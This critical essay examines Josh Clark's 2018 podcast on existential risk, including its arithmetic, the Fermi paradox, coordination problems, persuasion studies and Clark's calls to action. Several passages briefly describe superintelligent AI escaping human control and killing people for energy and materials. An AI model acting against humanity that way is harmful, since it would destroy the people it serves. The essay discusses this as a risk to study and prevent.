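# Josh Clark's call to action on existential risk in "The End of the World"

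## What is "The End of the World", and why does it call survival everyone's task?

"The End of the World with Josh Clark" is a ten-episode podcast from late 2018 about how humanity might destroy itself and what people alive now should do to prevent it. Clark is best known as co-host of "Stuff You Should Know", a general-knowledge podcast that began in 2008 and had reached a billion downloads by early 2019. He wrote and narrated "The End of the World" for HowStuffWorks and iHeartMedia, basing his script on interviews with philosophers, astronomers, physicists and biosafety specialists. The running order and dates here come from the publisher's listing, iHeartPodcasts' *The End Of The World with Josh Clark* (2018).

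| No. | Episode | Date in 2018 | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fermi Paradox | 7 November | Why humans see no other intelligent life |
| 2 | Great Filter | 7 November | Whether something stops life from spreading into space |
| 3 | X Risks | 7 November | Existential risks as that obstacle |
| 4 | Natural Risks | 14 November | Gamma-ray bursts, supernovae, a runaway greenhouse effect |
| 5 | Artificial Intelligence | 16 November | Machines that improve themselves beyond human control |
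| 6 | Biotechnology | 21 November | Pathogens that researchers make more dangerous |
| 7 | Physics Experiments | 23 November | Hazards of particle physics |
| 8 | Embracing Catastrophe | 28 November | Why people and countries handle such risks badly |
| 9 | End | 30 November | The call to action |
| 10 | Simulation Argument (epilogue) | 5 December | Whether we are simulated |

So listeners have had more than six hours of groundwork before Clark asks them for anything. In a launch statement carried by Radio Ink, a radio trade publication, he said that making the series had taken him from mere interest to the belief that "humanity is in real danger of going extinct by our own hand soon". He hoped listeners would come to agree and start doing something about it.

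Much of what persuaded Clark came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded and that closed in 2024. Clark told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson on StarTalk's *Cosmic Queries* that his series drew largely on Bostrom's work. Bostrom had spoken to him three times, although Bostrom's assistant told Clark that every media request had to pass a cost-benefit analysis. Clark was flattered until he realised that Bostrom "was talking through me" to reach a larger public. He didn't mind, and thought the cause worthwhile.

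That candid admission affects how much weight to give the agreement among his experts. The philosophers Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg also worked at FHI, and the only two interviewees in "End" are Ord and Sebastian Farquhar, who talks there about what FHI's role should be. The series does include people from outside FHI, such as the economist Robin Hanson and the Fermilab physicist Don Lincoln. But on how much danger humanity is in, Clark mostly heard from colleagues who had developed their views together.

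### Why extinction is a different kind of disaster

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Clark explains the idea by comparing a disaster that leaves 1% of people alive with one that kills everyone. The death tolls are close, but only the first disaster leaves survivors who could eventually rebuild. In 2018, 1% of the world's 7.6 billion people was 76 million, more than the population of France. The philosopher Derek Parfit made much the same comparison in 1984 and concluded that going from 99% dead to 100% dead is far worse than going from peace to 99% dead.

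The comparison also shows why trial and error fails for existential risks. People have made most technologies safe by learning from accidents. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find out why and engineers change the design. The first existential catastrophe would leave nobody to investigate it, so people have to work out the danger in advance, sometimes for technology that nobody has built yet. Clark thinks humans are poorly prepared to do this because almost nothing in their history has required it.

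Clark ranks artificial intelligence first among the dangers. On StarTalk, he explained that researchers already had the pieces of a superintelligent machine but did not know how to give it "friendliness", the older term for designing an AI to act in human interests. He warned against the common assumption that a machine would become friendly simply by becoming intelligent enough, and said that work on friendliness was not keeping up with work on capability. He also said that everyone who warns about existential risks puts AI at the top, a stronger claim than his rather Oxford-heavy set of interviews could support.

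### From a dangerous century to a common duty

In "The End of the World", Clark argues that the next century or two looks like the most dangerous period in human history, because humans have recently begun to acquire technologies that could kill everyone and have not learned to control them. Earlier generations lacked the means to end the species. Later generations, Clark says, will either never exist or will live after technological maturity, his name for the point at which humanity has its dangerous technologies safely under control. So only the people alive now, and perhaps a few generations after them, can act, and Clark tells his listeners that they appear to be "the most vitally important humans who have ever lived".

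He also gives a deliberately low estimate of how many future lives depend on them. He assumes that Earth supports a billion people at a time, fewer than a seventh of its population in 2018, for a billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far, so for each of them another 100,000 would still be to come. Bostrom had published the same calculation in 2013. It leaves out space, and with it what Bostrom calls the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that humanity could one day reach and use.

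A number this size outweighs nearly anything compared with it. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth 10¹⁶ ÷ 10⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives on average, more people than are alive today. The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on two assumptions that a listener could easily miss.

One is ethical. The sum gives a possible life 500 million years from now the same weight as a life in progress, and many philosophers deny that failing to create a person is a loss comparable to a death. Someone who agrees with them still has a strong reason to prevent extinction, since it would kill everyone alive today, but loses the reason for ranking prevention so far above every other cause.

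The other assumption is that the danger passes. A billion years of survival requires the risk to fall almost to zero after the present crisis and stay there. Suppose instead that humanity gets through and then faces a steady 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction every century. It would last about 1,000 more centuries on average, or 100,000 years. With a billion people alive at a time, that makes 10¹² lives, one ten-thousandth of Clark's figure. Clark's argument therefore depends heavily on technological maturity, but he concedes in "End" that counting on it for protection may be just another case of techno-optimism, the faith that new technology will rescue us from any problem.

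### Why nobody has enough reason to pay

Even if all this holds, it places a duty on a generation, and a listener could reasonably answer that governments should handle it. The economics in "Embracing Catastrophe" helps explain why Clark does not leave the task to governments alone. Safety from extinction is a global public good, which means that everyone in the world benefits whether or not they helped pay for it. If a country with 1% of the world's people funds a safety programme by itself, it bears the whole cost, while 99% of the benefit goes to other countries that it cannot exclude. Each country therefore does better, on a narrow view, by waiting for another to pay. Economists call someone who benefits without contributing a free rider. If every country tries to free ride, the world buys too little safety, even though all of them would be better off had they all paid.

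The problem is much worse across generations. On the 10¹⁶ estimate, the people alive today are fewer than one in a million of those who stand to gain. The rest cannot pay, vote or sign a treaty, which makes them free riders on the present generation. iHeartPodcasts calls them "freeloaders" in its summary of the episode, which is slightly unfair, because an ordinary free rider could contribute and chooses not to. Still, nobody can bargain with the unborn, whereas countries can bargain with each other over cost or penalise those that hold out. Governments can borrow and leave some of the bill to their citizens' grandchildren, but that is a tiny share of the people who would benefit over a billion years.

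This supports Clark's appeal to the public fairly well. If no government has enough reason of its own to act, the pressure has to come from people who care about strangers and descendants. But he probably understates what self-interest can do. If the danger falls within the next century or two, many of its likely victims are alive now or will be the children of people who are. A large, rich country that believed this might find the work worth paying for to protect its own citizens, whatever other countries did. So part of the problem is that governments do not yet believe it, and persuasion can help with that.

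### Is this generation really so special?

Clark bases part of his case for the danger on the Fermi paradox. As Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) explains it, the galaxy has so many stars that even a tiny chance of intelligent life at each should yield thousands of civilisations, and any that arose millions of years ago has had time to spread across the galaxy or otherwise make itself obvious. Yet astronomers see no sign of any. Hanson's answer is the Great Filter, the hypothesis that almost nothing gets past some step between dead matter and a spacefaring civilisation. That step may be behind us, perhaps in the origin of life, in which case humanity has already been lucky. If it is ahead, something destroys nearly every civilisation at about our stage. Clark suspects that it is ahead and consists of existential risks.

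Two of Clark's interviewees had published a rival explanation five months before the series began. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued that the puzzle comes from mishandling uncertainty. The usual reasoning relies on the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the share of stars with planets and the share of suitable planets on which life begins. People enter a single best guess for each factor, even though scientists' uncertainty about some of them spans many powers of ten.

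A toy example from the paper shows how much this matters. Nine factors are multiplied to give the chance of a civilisation at any one star, and we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means about 100 civilisations, and an empty galaxy looks all but impossible. If each factor instead varies over its whole range, the average is still 100 civilisations, but the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few very low factors are enough to empty it. The high average comes from the minority of cases in which the galaxy is crowded.

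New Space Economy's *Paper* (2023) reports that, with realistic ranges in place of the toy ones, the chance that we are alone is 30–52% for our galaxy and 10–38% for the observable universe. When Sandberg and colleagues also count the silence as evidence, the chance rises to 53–99.6% for the galaxy and 39–85% for the observable universe, depending on how much one thinks astronomers would have noticed by now.

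Given these numbers, an empty sky is not very surprising, and explaining it doesn't require something that destroys every civilisation. There could still be a filter in Hanson's broad sense, because if life almost never starts, that is itself an early filter. But the empty sky is no longer a reason to infer that a filter lies ahead of us.

In "End", Clark accepts that humans may always have been alone and that the Great Filter hypothesis may be faulty, but says the danger remains because people are building technologies that could kill everyone, and nobody is coming to help. That seems right, since an engineered virus is just as dangerous whatever happened on other planets. But the lack of any sign of alien life was his only evidence that did not depend on forecasting particular technologies. Without it, his claim that this is the most dangerous period in history has to rest on the separate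 cases for AI, biotechnology and physics experiments. Human extinction would also matter more if Earth has the only intelligent life in the observable universe, because it would end all of it, at least until something else evolved.

Something about the claim is still odd, and the 10¹⁶ estimate makes it odder. If that many people are still to come, it would be a remarkable coincidence to be among the tiny early group on whom all of them depend. In his epilogue, Clark offers the explanation that we may be a simulation of that group.

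In *Episode 10*, a published extract from the epilogue, Clark (2019) adapts an argument of Bostrom's, using a computer game as an example. Between 2000 and 2010, people bought 125 million copies of The Sims, a game about simulated people living ordinary lives. Suppose that our descendants buy as many copies of a program that simulates their ancestors, and that the simulated people cannot tell they are simulated. There would then be 125 million simulated versions of our world and one original, so the chance that we live in the original would be about 1 in 125 million. (Clark gives the chance that we are simulated as 99.999992%, but it should be 99.9999992%.) Even a single simulation would reduce the chance that we live in the original to 50%.

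This creates a problem for the appeal in "End". If humanity dies out soon, nobody runs the simulations, and we are real but doomed. If it survives and runs them, we are probably not the people whose choices decided whether it survived. The appeal makes straightforward sense only if humanity survives and its descendants run few or no such simulations. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, keeps that possibility open as one of the three branches of his argument, alongside early extinction and being simulated. Clark's calculation excludes it because he assumes from the start that the simulations will happen.

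A listener who accepts his odds still has some reason to act. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake in the original world, a 1-in-125-million chance of being in it amounts to 80 million lives on average.

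## Does Clark expect humanity to survive?

On balance, Clark does not expect humanity to survive. On StarTalk in January 2019, eight weeks after his epilogue came out, he called himself "deeply hopeful" about humanity's future, but then gave humanity "a very low chance" of reaching technological maturity. He did not give a number.

That is a good deal gloomier than the views of the people he learned from. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Even if that risk stayed the same for three centuries, about the longest Clark thinks the dangerous period might last, humanity would have a 58% chance of getting through. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, cite a survey of 80 specialists whose median estimate was a 6% chance of extinction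 this century. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because technological maturity is harder to achieve than bare survival. Still, Clark seems to have added some pessimism of his own, mostly about how people behave, judging by the obstacles he lists.

### Why the odds look bad

Clark says in "End" that people prefer not to think about sudden extinction and that their brains cope badly with planning over centuries. People also tend to judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples of it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, and nobody can recall a human extinction. Clark compares predicting the effects of future technology with asking someone in the 1950s how clearing the Amazon would change cloud formation around the world. That seems fair, but people who can't trace the consequences of a technology may overestimate its dangers as easily as they underestimate them.

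Clark also worries about greed. He cites the tobacco, fossil fuel, antifreeze and infant formula industries, which he says put profit ahead of well-being for years worldwide. Extinction would kill shareholders as well as customers, which ought to make companies more careful. But a company that expects its rivals to build a dangerous technology anyway gains little safety by holding back, and it loses market share. So greed probably increases the risk of extinction mainly through competition.

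Countries also compete. Each has a motive to free-ride on the others' safety spending, and Clark expects some to continue research that the rest of the world has judged too risky. A country that ignores a climate treaty adds only its own emissions to the problem, but a single country could release a pathogen that kills everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 countries are able to release such a pathogen and that each is 95% likely to keep to an agreement, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep to it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

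Clark's last obstacle is that small risks add up. He asks listeners to combine the dangers from every containment laboratory, every particle collider, every self-improving neural network and technologies that nobody has thought of yet. (He overstated the danger from neural networks, which in 2018 got better at set tasks through training but could not repeatedly redesign themselves.) If, for illustration, all these sources together carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the chance of extinction within 200 years would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Natural risks are far smaller. Ord told the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2021 that his best guess for them was about 1 in 10,000 per century, given that humanity has already lasted some 2,000 centuries.

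The 18% figure assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. If the risk started at 0.1% and people cut it by 5% every year, the total chance of extinction, over all future time, would be only about 2%. Clark's calculation is therefore a good argument for working to reduce the risk, but it doesn't show that we are doomed.

### A commission with an army

In "Embracing Catastrophe", Clark considers a drastic answer to the coordination problem. He imagines a world commission that can watch everyone and use military force to stop dangerous research anywhere. This would be a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making process at the highest level. The commission might bring humanity through the dangerous period, but it might also keep its powers afterwards and become a permanent dictatorship.

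A tyranny under the commission could realistically be permanent. Past dictatorships have ended through revolt, defeat in war, foreign pressure or succession struggles. A commission with total surveillance could detect a revolt while its leaders were still planning it, and no foreign power would be left to defeat it. An endless tyranny would also count as an existential catastrophe, since it would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. If we treat it as equally bad as extinction, and suppose that the commission could remove the whole 18% risk in the illustration above, the commission is worth having only if its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny is below 18%. Nobody has good evidence for that chance, but it doesn't seem obviously low for a body with no rivals.

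Creating the commission is also a problem. Countries that could agree to hand over their armies could presumably agree to the much smaller step of controlling a few kinds of research. If they can't agree, someone has to impose the commission by force.

In "End", Clark returns to the use of force and asks whether the rest of the world should invade a country that refuses to comply. In strictly rational terms, he says, toppling one government is a small harm compared with extinction, even if its people elected it. He then points to the deaths and social disruption an invasion would cause, and asks, without answering, whether humanity would go that far if it had to.

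Clark is not suspicious enough of the "strictly rational" part. On the estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, an invasion that killed ten million people would save as many lives as it took, in expectation, if it cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion. No intelligence service could measure a difference that small, so the same reasoning could excuse almost any war. The plan also fails against the countries that matter most. The United States and China lead in AI and both have nuclear weapons, so invading either could start a catastrophe of its own, and the coordination problem Clark describes remains largely unsolved.

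### Why not wait for a rescue?

A more comfortable answer is techno-optimism. Clark uses wheat to explain both its appeal and what is wrong with it.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines on that scale never came, and much of the credit belongs to Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder. Borlaug had bred disease-resistant wheat with short, stiff stems, which farmers could fertilise heavily without the plants falling over under the weight of their grain. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, the year Borlaug won the Nobel Peace Prize.

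The new wheat also caused problems that took longer to appear. It needed a lot of fertiliser and water to give its best yields. Fertiliser ran off into rivers, and farmers in Punjab pumped groundwater faster than rain could replace it. Clark objects that a technical rescue can create new problems that need rescues of their own. He is right, but this is a fairly weak objection on its own, since falling water tables are much better than mass starvation.

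Borlaug started work in Mexico in 1944, 24 years before Ehrlich's book, and his wheat was already growing in India and Pakistan when the book came out. If breeders had waited for a bestseller to alarm the public, they would have started about a quarter of a century too late. The story people tell to show that technology always arrives in time is therefore about researchers who began before most people knew there was an emergency. The wheat would also have saved some people even if it had come late, because a famine can be partial, whereas a defence against extinction must be ready in time to save anyone.

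### Hope at long odds

Clark begins his case for optimism in "The End of the World" by saying that humans are ingenious and, like other animals, fight when cornered. He offers the first atomic test as a precedent. But a cornered animal can see what it is fighting, and Clark spends much of the series explaining that people may not notice an existential risk until it is too late. Ingenuity helped against famine because people started applying it early.

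Ord gives a different reason for hope. He thinks the importance of preventing extinction is obvious enough that people will eventually accept it as "a central moral issue of our time", though much more slowly than they should. Clark sides with him against the pessimists and tells listeners, "We can do this." He warns that humanity might unite, do everything right and still miss some fatal detail, but he never mentions in "End" that he thinks humanity's chances are very low. Someone who heard only the series would probably think he is more optimistic than he is.

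The hope can still be sincere. A patient may join a trial of a drug that helps one person in twenty, hoping to be that person without expecting it. The patient has a reason to join because of the difference the drug could make. Similarly, if humanity has a 5% chance of surviving when nobody tries and an 8% chance when many people do, trying adds three percentage points, as much as raising the chance from 90% to 93%. A bleak forecast is a reason to stop trying only if the odds are bleak because nothing anyone does will change them.

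In Brooklyn Paper's *Doomsday talk*, Clark said he became despondent while making the series, then turned to informing people, wanting to "raise the alarm without being alarmist". On *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on existential risk, he said that hope had emerged naturally from the research and that he had come to love people more because he saw how close to the edge they were. He also said he almost had a panic attack at the thought of such a good future lying so close to disaster.

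Another guest on that podcast, Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, defined existential hope as choosing to make a difference while knowing that success isn't guaranteed. She suggested people ask themselves whether they can help to save the future. She said anyone who honestly answers no might do better to enjoy the time they have, an option Clark doesn't give his listeners.

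### What would be lost

Near the end of "End", Clark imagines the world after human extinction. Nobody sings, writes books or reads the old ones. There are no jokes, no friends to spend an evening with and no quiet moments alone at sunrise. Buildings crumble, and the universe goes on, perhaps with no one in it who can wonder about it.

Clark then offers some comfort, saying that life on Earth has survived at least five mass extinctions and would almost certainly survive ours. Another animal might evolve intelligence, build ships and face the Great Filter itself. On StarTalk, he and Tyson settled on the capybara, a very large South American rodent, as the likely candidate. Tyson objected that intelligence doesn't always help a species survive, and that cockroaches do well without much of it. Clark more or less agreed, and said there was every reason to believe that the capybaras would wipe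 themselves out too.

The comfort also depends on what kills us. An engineered human virus might leave most other animals alone, but a superintelligent machine that killed humans for the planet's energy and materials would have no obvious reason to spare them. Clark ranks AI as the top danger.

### Do such appeals work?

Clark asks people to see extinction as far worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Most people don't see it that way at first. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 1,251 people in Britain to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead or the step from 80% to 100% was worse. Different groups read different versions of the question, and 855 Americans later took the same test.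 The table gives the share who thought the second step was worse.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and any survivors' descendants have a very long and much happier future | 77% | 67% |

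The zebra result suggests that thinking about human victims draws attention away from the loss of the future, since 80% dead is already an unimaginable number of victims. The sterility result also suggests this, but in the American sample it could have been chance. If the effect is real, vivid descriptions of people dying may work against Clark's argument. His elegy avoids this problem, perhaps by instinct, because it describes an absence and hardly mentions death.

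Telling participants that the future would be good made the biggest difference to their judgements, which favours Clark's mixture of alarm and hope. People who expect little from the future have less reason to mourn its loss. But the happy-future version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some of the effect may have come from that. The experiment also measured only a judgement made minutes after reading a paragraph, not whether anyone went on to live differently.

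Getting people to put extinction risk ahead of other causes looks harder. When Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Fatalism doesn't seem to explain this, because 92% of another American sample said humanity could do something to reduce the risk.

Coleman and colleagues then tried two ways of changing people's priorities. In the first, half of the 1,000 participants began by considering a risk to a city of a million people, so that the much larger stakes of extinction would stand out. This half said extinction would have to be 9.5% likely (the median answer) before it became society's top priority, compared with 20% for the others. But when participants compared extinction with specific issues such as healthcare, on a scale from −3 to +3, the two groups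 gave it almost the same priority (0.64 and 0.54), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The second attempt comes closer to Clark's reasoning. Some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. They gave extinction no higher priority than participants without the training did, and they thought it less likely, with a median estimate of 5% instead of 12%. A short arithmetic lesson differs from a ten-part series by a familiar host, but the result should worry anyone who relies on the number 10¹⁶ to persuade people.

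*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from surveys of people at Harvard, taken before and after an hour-long event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

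Like Clark's listeners, this audience chose to come. That weakens the evidence, because 93% agreed before the talk that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, which left little room for the increase to 96%. The study also had no comparison group, Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted until the following week.

The best large test of what people do after hearing bad news concerns climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 short messages and exercises among more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. One of them, a doom message about the damage climate change would do, raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any of the others. Participants could also earn real trees for a planting charity by doing a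 tedious number-checking task. None of the 11 made people do more of this task, and the doom message made them do less.

Extinction risk differs from climate change in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Most participants had been hearing about climate change for years, so a first encounter with existential risk might affect people more. But Vlasceanu and colleagues could offer people a useful task that took only minutes, helping to get trees planted, and there is no comparable task for engineered viruses or superintelligent machines.

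## What does Clark ask listeners to do, and could it work?

Clark does give his listeners things to do, but none of them has a result as plain as a planted tree. The transcript of "End" on the podcast app Metacast has him making five requests, in this order:

1. Talk about existential risks.
2. Read the articles and papers that people are already writing about them.
3. Follow people who discuss them on social media, such as David Pearce, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Sebastian Farquhar.
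4. Ask elected representatives about them.
5. Start a movement.

Clark is specific only about whom to follow, and his list is odd. Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes mainly about AI. Pearce, a philosopher who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, is better known for wanting to abolish suffering through biotechnology, which is a different cause. None of the three is a biologist, although Clark devotes an episode to engineered pathogens.

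Clark recommends no particular article or paper in "End". On StarTalk he admitted that a layperson has to "grind those up" to understand them, which he said was one reason he made his podcast. He also praised the Future of Life Institute's podcast, which is probably a better starting point for most people, and mentioned a hashtag he had started for further discussion, #EOTWJoshClark.

Clark offers listeners little to join beyond a hashtag. He doesn't ask them to support a law or a treaty, or to give money. Yet when a StarTalk listener asked how to foster peace, Clark answered that it seems to come from "the organizations and the institutions that we build". Preventing extinction probably depends on organizations and institutions too.

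A hypothetical example shows why a shared demand matters. iHeartMedia's *iHeartRadio and HowStuffWorks Announce New iHeartRadio Original Podcast* (2018) credits "Stuff You Should Know" with more than 900 million downloads over 1,100 episodes, or about 800,000 each. Suppose 800,000 Americans heard "The End of the World" and one in a thousand wrote to Congress. Each of the 535 members would get one or two vague letters about extinction, which they could answer politely and forget. If all 800 people instead asked the 30 members of one committee for the same change to the same bill, each member would get about 27 letters about an upcoming vote.

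Listeners could have made specific demands in 2018. In December 2017 the US government had ended a three-year pause on funding experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. Its new review rules covered only research that the health department funded. A listener could have asked a representative whether private laboratories should have to follow the same rules. That question is much harder to answer with a form letter than a general appeal about existential risk.

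Clark had a better excuse for being vague about AI. In TechRadar's *'AI could send us back to the stone age'*, he said the first step was to get researchers to admit the problem was real, and the next was to work out how to program friendliness. He also thought a superintelligent AI could be the greatest invention in history, able to meet every human need for eternity. That position is hard to turn into a slogan, because it supports the technology only once it is safe, and nobody knows how to make it safe.

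### The environmental movement as a model

Clark thinks a movement could succeed because the environmental movement did. He says it began with a handful of books by the Club of Rome, Ehrlich (whose famine forecast failed) and, above all, Rachel Carson. Her *Silent Spring* (1962) described what DDT and other pesticides were doing to wildlife. Clark says that in less than ten years, the world went from being unaware of environmental problems to having government agencies to deal with them.

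Clark is right about the ten years. *Silent Spring* came out in September 1962. Sweden opened its environmental protection agency in 1967, and the United States opened its own in December 1970. By the end of 1971, Britain, France, Canada and Japan each had a national environment department or agency. The American agency banned most uses of DDT in June 1972, three months before the book's tenth anniversary.

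Clark is less reliable on the books. The Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people, published *The Limits to Growth* in March 1972, after all those agencies had opened, so it can't have helped to start the movement. "Ignorance" is also too strong. A smog in London killed at least 4,000 people in December 1952, and Parliament passed a Clean Air Act in 1956, six years before Carson's book.

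Carson's readers also had a target, because they knew which chemicals she objected to and who was spraying them. In 1967 a group that had gone to court to stop the spraying of DDT on Long Island founded the Environmental Defense Fund, so alarmed readers could now donate to people who were bringing lawsuits. Clark's account goes straight from the books to the agencies and leaves out organizations like this one, which his own listeners would have to build.

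Ord draws a broader lesson from the same history, saying in "End" that a concern can begin outside common-sense morality and "within a generation" become part of the ordinary ethics that children everywhere grow up with. This happened with the environment, at least in many countries. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels more than doubled between 1972 and 2018, so teaching people to care was evidently easier than getting them to give up something as useful as fossil fuels.

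A generation may also be too long to wait. Clark told StarTalk that superintelligent AI could conceivably arrive "at any time". If he is right, a movement that began in 2018 and succeeded in the 2040s could easily be too late.

### Pollution that people could smell

The biggest problem with Clark's model is that pollution was visible and local. In 1969 oil from a blown-out well covered beaches at Santa Barbara in California, and the Cuyahoga River in Ohio caught fire. Brooklyn Paper advertised a live version of "The End of the World" at the Bell House, a short walk from the Gowanus Canal, which the federal government put on its list of priority clean-up sites in 2010. Residents can see for themselves that the canal is polluted, whereas Clark used a ten-part podcast to explain existential risks.

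People cannot see an existential catastrophe before it happens, and as Clark told TechRadar, "there are no do-overs". He doesn't count even climate change as an existential risk, because he thinks survivors could rebuild over tens of thousands of years. Successful prevention is also harder to see than, say, the cleanup of a river, because life goes on as usual and the voters who paid for it can't tell whether they needed to.

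The response to ozone depletion is a better precedent for Clark than *Silent Spring*. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1978 the United States banned most spray cans that used them, seven years before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. So a government can act on a calculation about an invisible danger. But countries didn't agree on worldwide limits until 1987, after the hole had appeared. It also helped that few companies made the gases and that chemists could develop substitutes.

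AI looks harder to campaign against than smog, because people want what AI can do and hardly anyone wanted smog. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligence. Even he told Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence people could steer and control might bring abundance on a scale that would otherwise be impossible.

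A smaller disaster could prompt action on existential risk, as the burning river did on water pollution. COVID-19 was a fairly good test of this, since it killed millions of people and showed how quickly a virus could spread. Such a visible warning seems to help, but slowly. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in response, but only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began.

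### A settlement in space

Clark's most concrete proposal is a worldwide project to settle space. He accepts that it might take hundreds of years, and says this is a reason to begin now. His two main arguments for it are that people living elsewhere could carry on if a catastrophe struck Earth, and that an earlier start would mean a larger cosmic endowment, because the expansion of the universe is steadily moving matter out of humanity's reach.

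The argument from expansion is very weak. Bostrom answered it in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), fifteen years before the series. He accepted that delay wastes an enormous amount of energy and matter, but galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could affect would last for years or decades. If the future is a billion years long, making it one percentage point more likely is worth ten million years of delay. Someone who wants the largest possible future should therefore care far more about safety than speed.

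The case for putting safety first is even stronger on Ord's estimates. In *The Precipice*, he estimates that the part of the universe humanity could affect shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, so waiting a century would lose about one part in 50 million. If spending that century on safety cut the risk of extinction by even one in a million, the gain would be about 50 times the loss.

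Bostrom's argument doesn't weaken the case for a backup population, which is itself a safety measure. But a settlement protects people only from disasters that stay on Earth. It might help against an engineered virus, but it would do little against some physics disasters or a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably build rockets to reach it. On StarTalk, Clark chose a bubble of low-energy vacuum as the way he would like to die, because it would spread at the speed of light and nobody would see it coming. A bubble that started on Earth would reach Mars in at most 22 minutes.

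Ord's one-in-six estimate for the next century includes a one-in-ten risk from AI. Even if a settlement could already survive everything except AI, it would remove less than half of the total risk, about 7 of 17 percentage points. That would still be a great achievement, but nobody could build such a settlement soon.

A backup population has to live without help from Earth, perhaps forever. Crews have occupied the International Space Station since 2000, and they still depend on deliveries. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a giant greenhouse in Arizona, to see whether they could live in a closed ecosystem. Over 16 months the oxygen level fell from 21% to about 14%, and the operators had to pump more in. A Martian settlement would also need to make its own medicines, machine parts and computer chips. Even after a large asteroid strike, Antarctica would have breathable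 air and plenty of water, so it would be cheaper to start with a refuge there.

Clark says that people who study existential risk largely agree that the project should start as soon as possible. He cites no survey, and the claim looks wrong. Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published *On the Future* a month before the series began. He called it a "dangerous delusion" to think that space offers an escape from Earth's problems. The political scientist Daniel Deudney later argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make extinction more likely, partly by creating new rivals and new weapons. Many researchers think that humanity will have to leave Earth eventually to last for billions of years, and Clark seems to have treated that as agreement that leaving should be an immediate priority.

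He also hopes that working on such a project would unite people. The space station is the best evidence available, and it is discouraging. Russia and the United States have run it together for more than two decades and kept doing so after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but their cooperation did not prevent the invasion.

### What listeners did with it

The iHeartPodcasts series has an average rating of 4.9 out of 5, from 10,379 ratings across several podcast services, according to the industry newsletter Podnews. But people who finish a ten-part series about extinction and then rate it are mostly people who enjoyed it, and their ratings don't show whether they wrote to anyone.

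One favourable review suggests how a listener could miss the appeal altogether. Gabriella Rackoff reviewed the iHeartPodcasts series for the podcast agency Quill in November 2019. She wrote that she usually preferred podcasts she could apply directly to her life and career, and recommended this one as a chance to step outside that. She also described the risks as affecting whoever is "unlucky enough to face them", when Clark's whole point is that his listeners are those people. (She may not have listened very closely, since she also wrote that the series had no interviews.)

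Go Green Radio (2019), an environmental programme that had Clark on as a guest, distorted his message in another way. Its announcement closely followed the press release from the publisher, iHeartMedia, which said the risks might come from new technology. But the announcement promised a discussion of "how new technology seeks to address them", which is the techno-optimism Clark had warned against.

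The series did get some people talking, as Clark had asked. The Christian podcast The God Journey devoted an episode, *The End of the World (#907)*, to what existential risks mean for believers. Its notes open with a line from "End" about how no earlier humans could have wiped out the species. The hosts discussed answering the danger with faith in God's work instead of fear, but they didn't discuss what to ask a government for.

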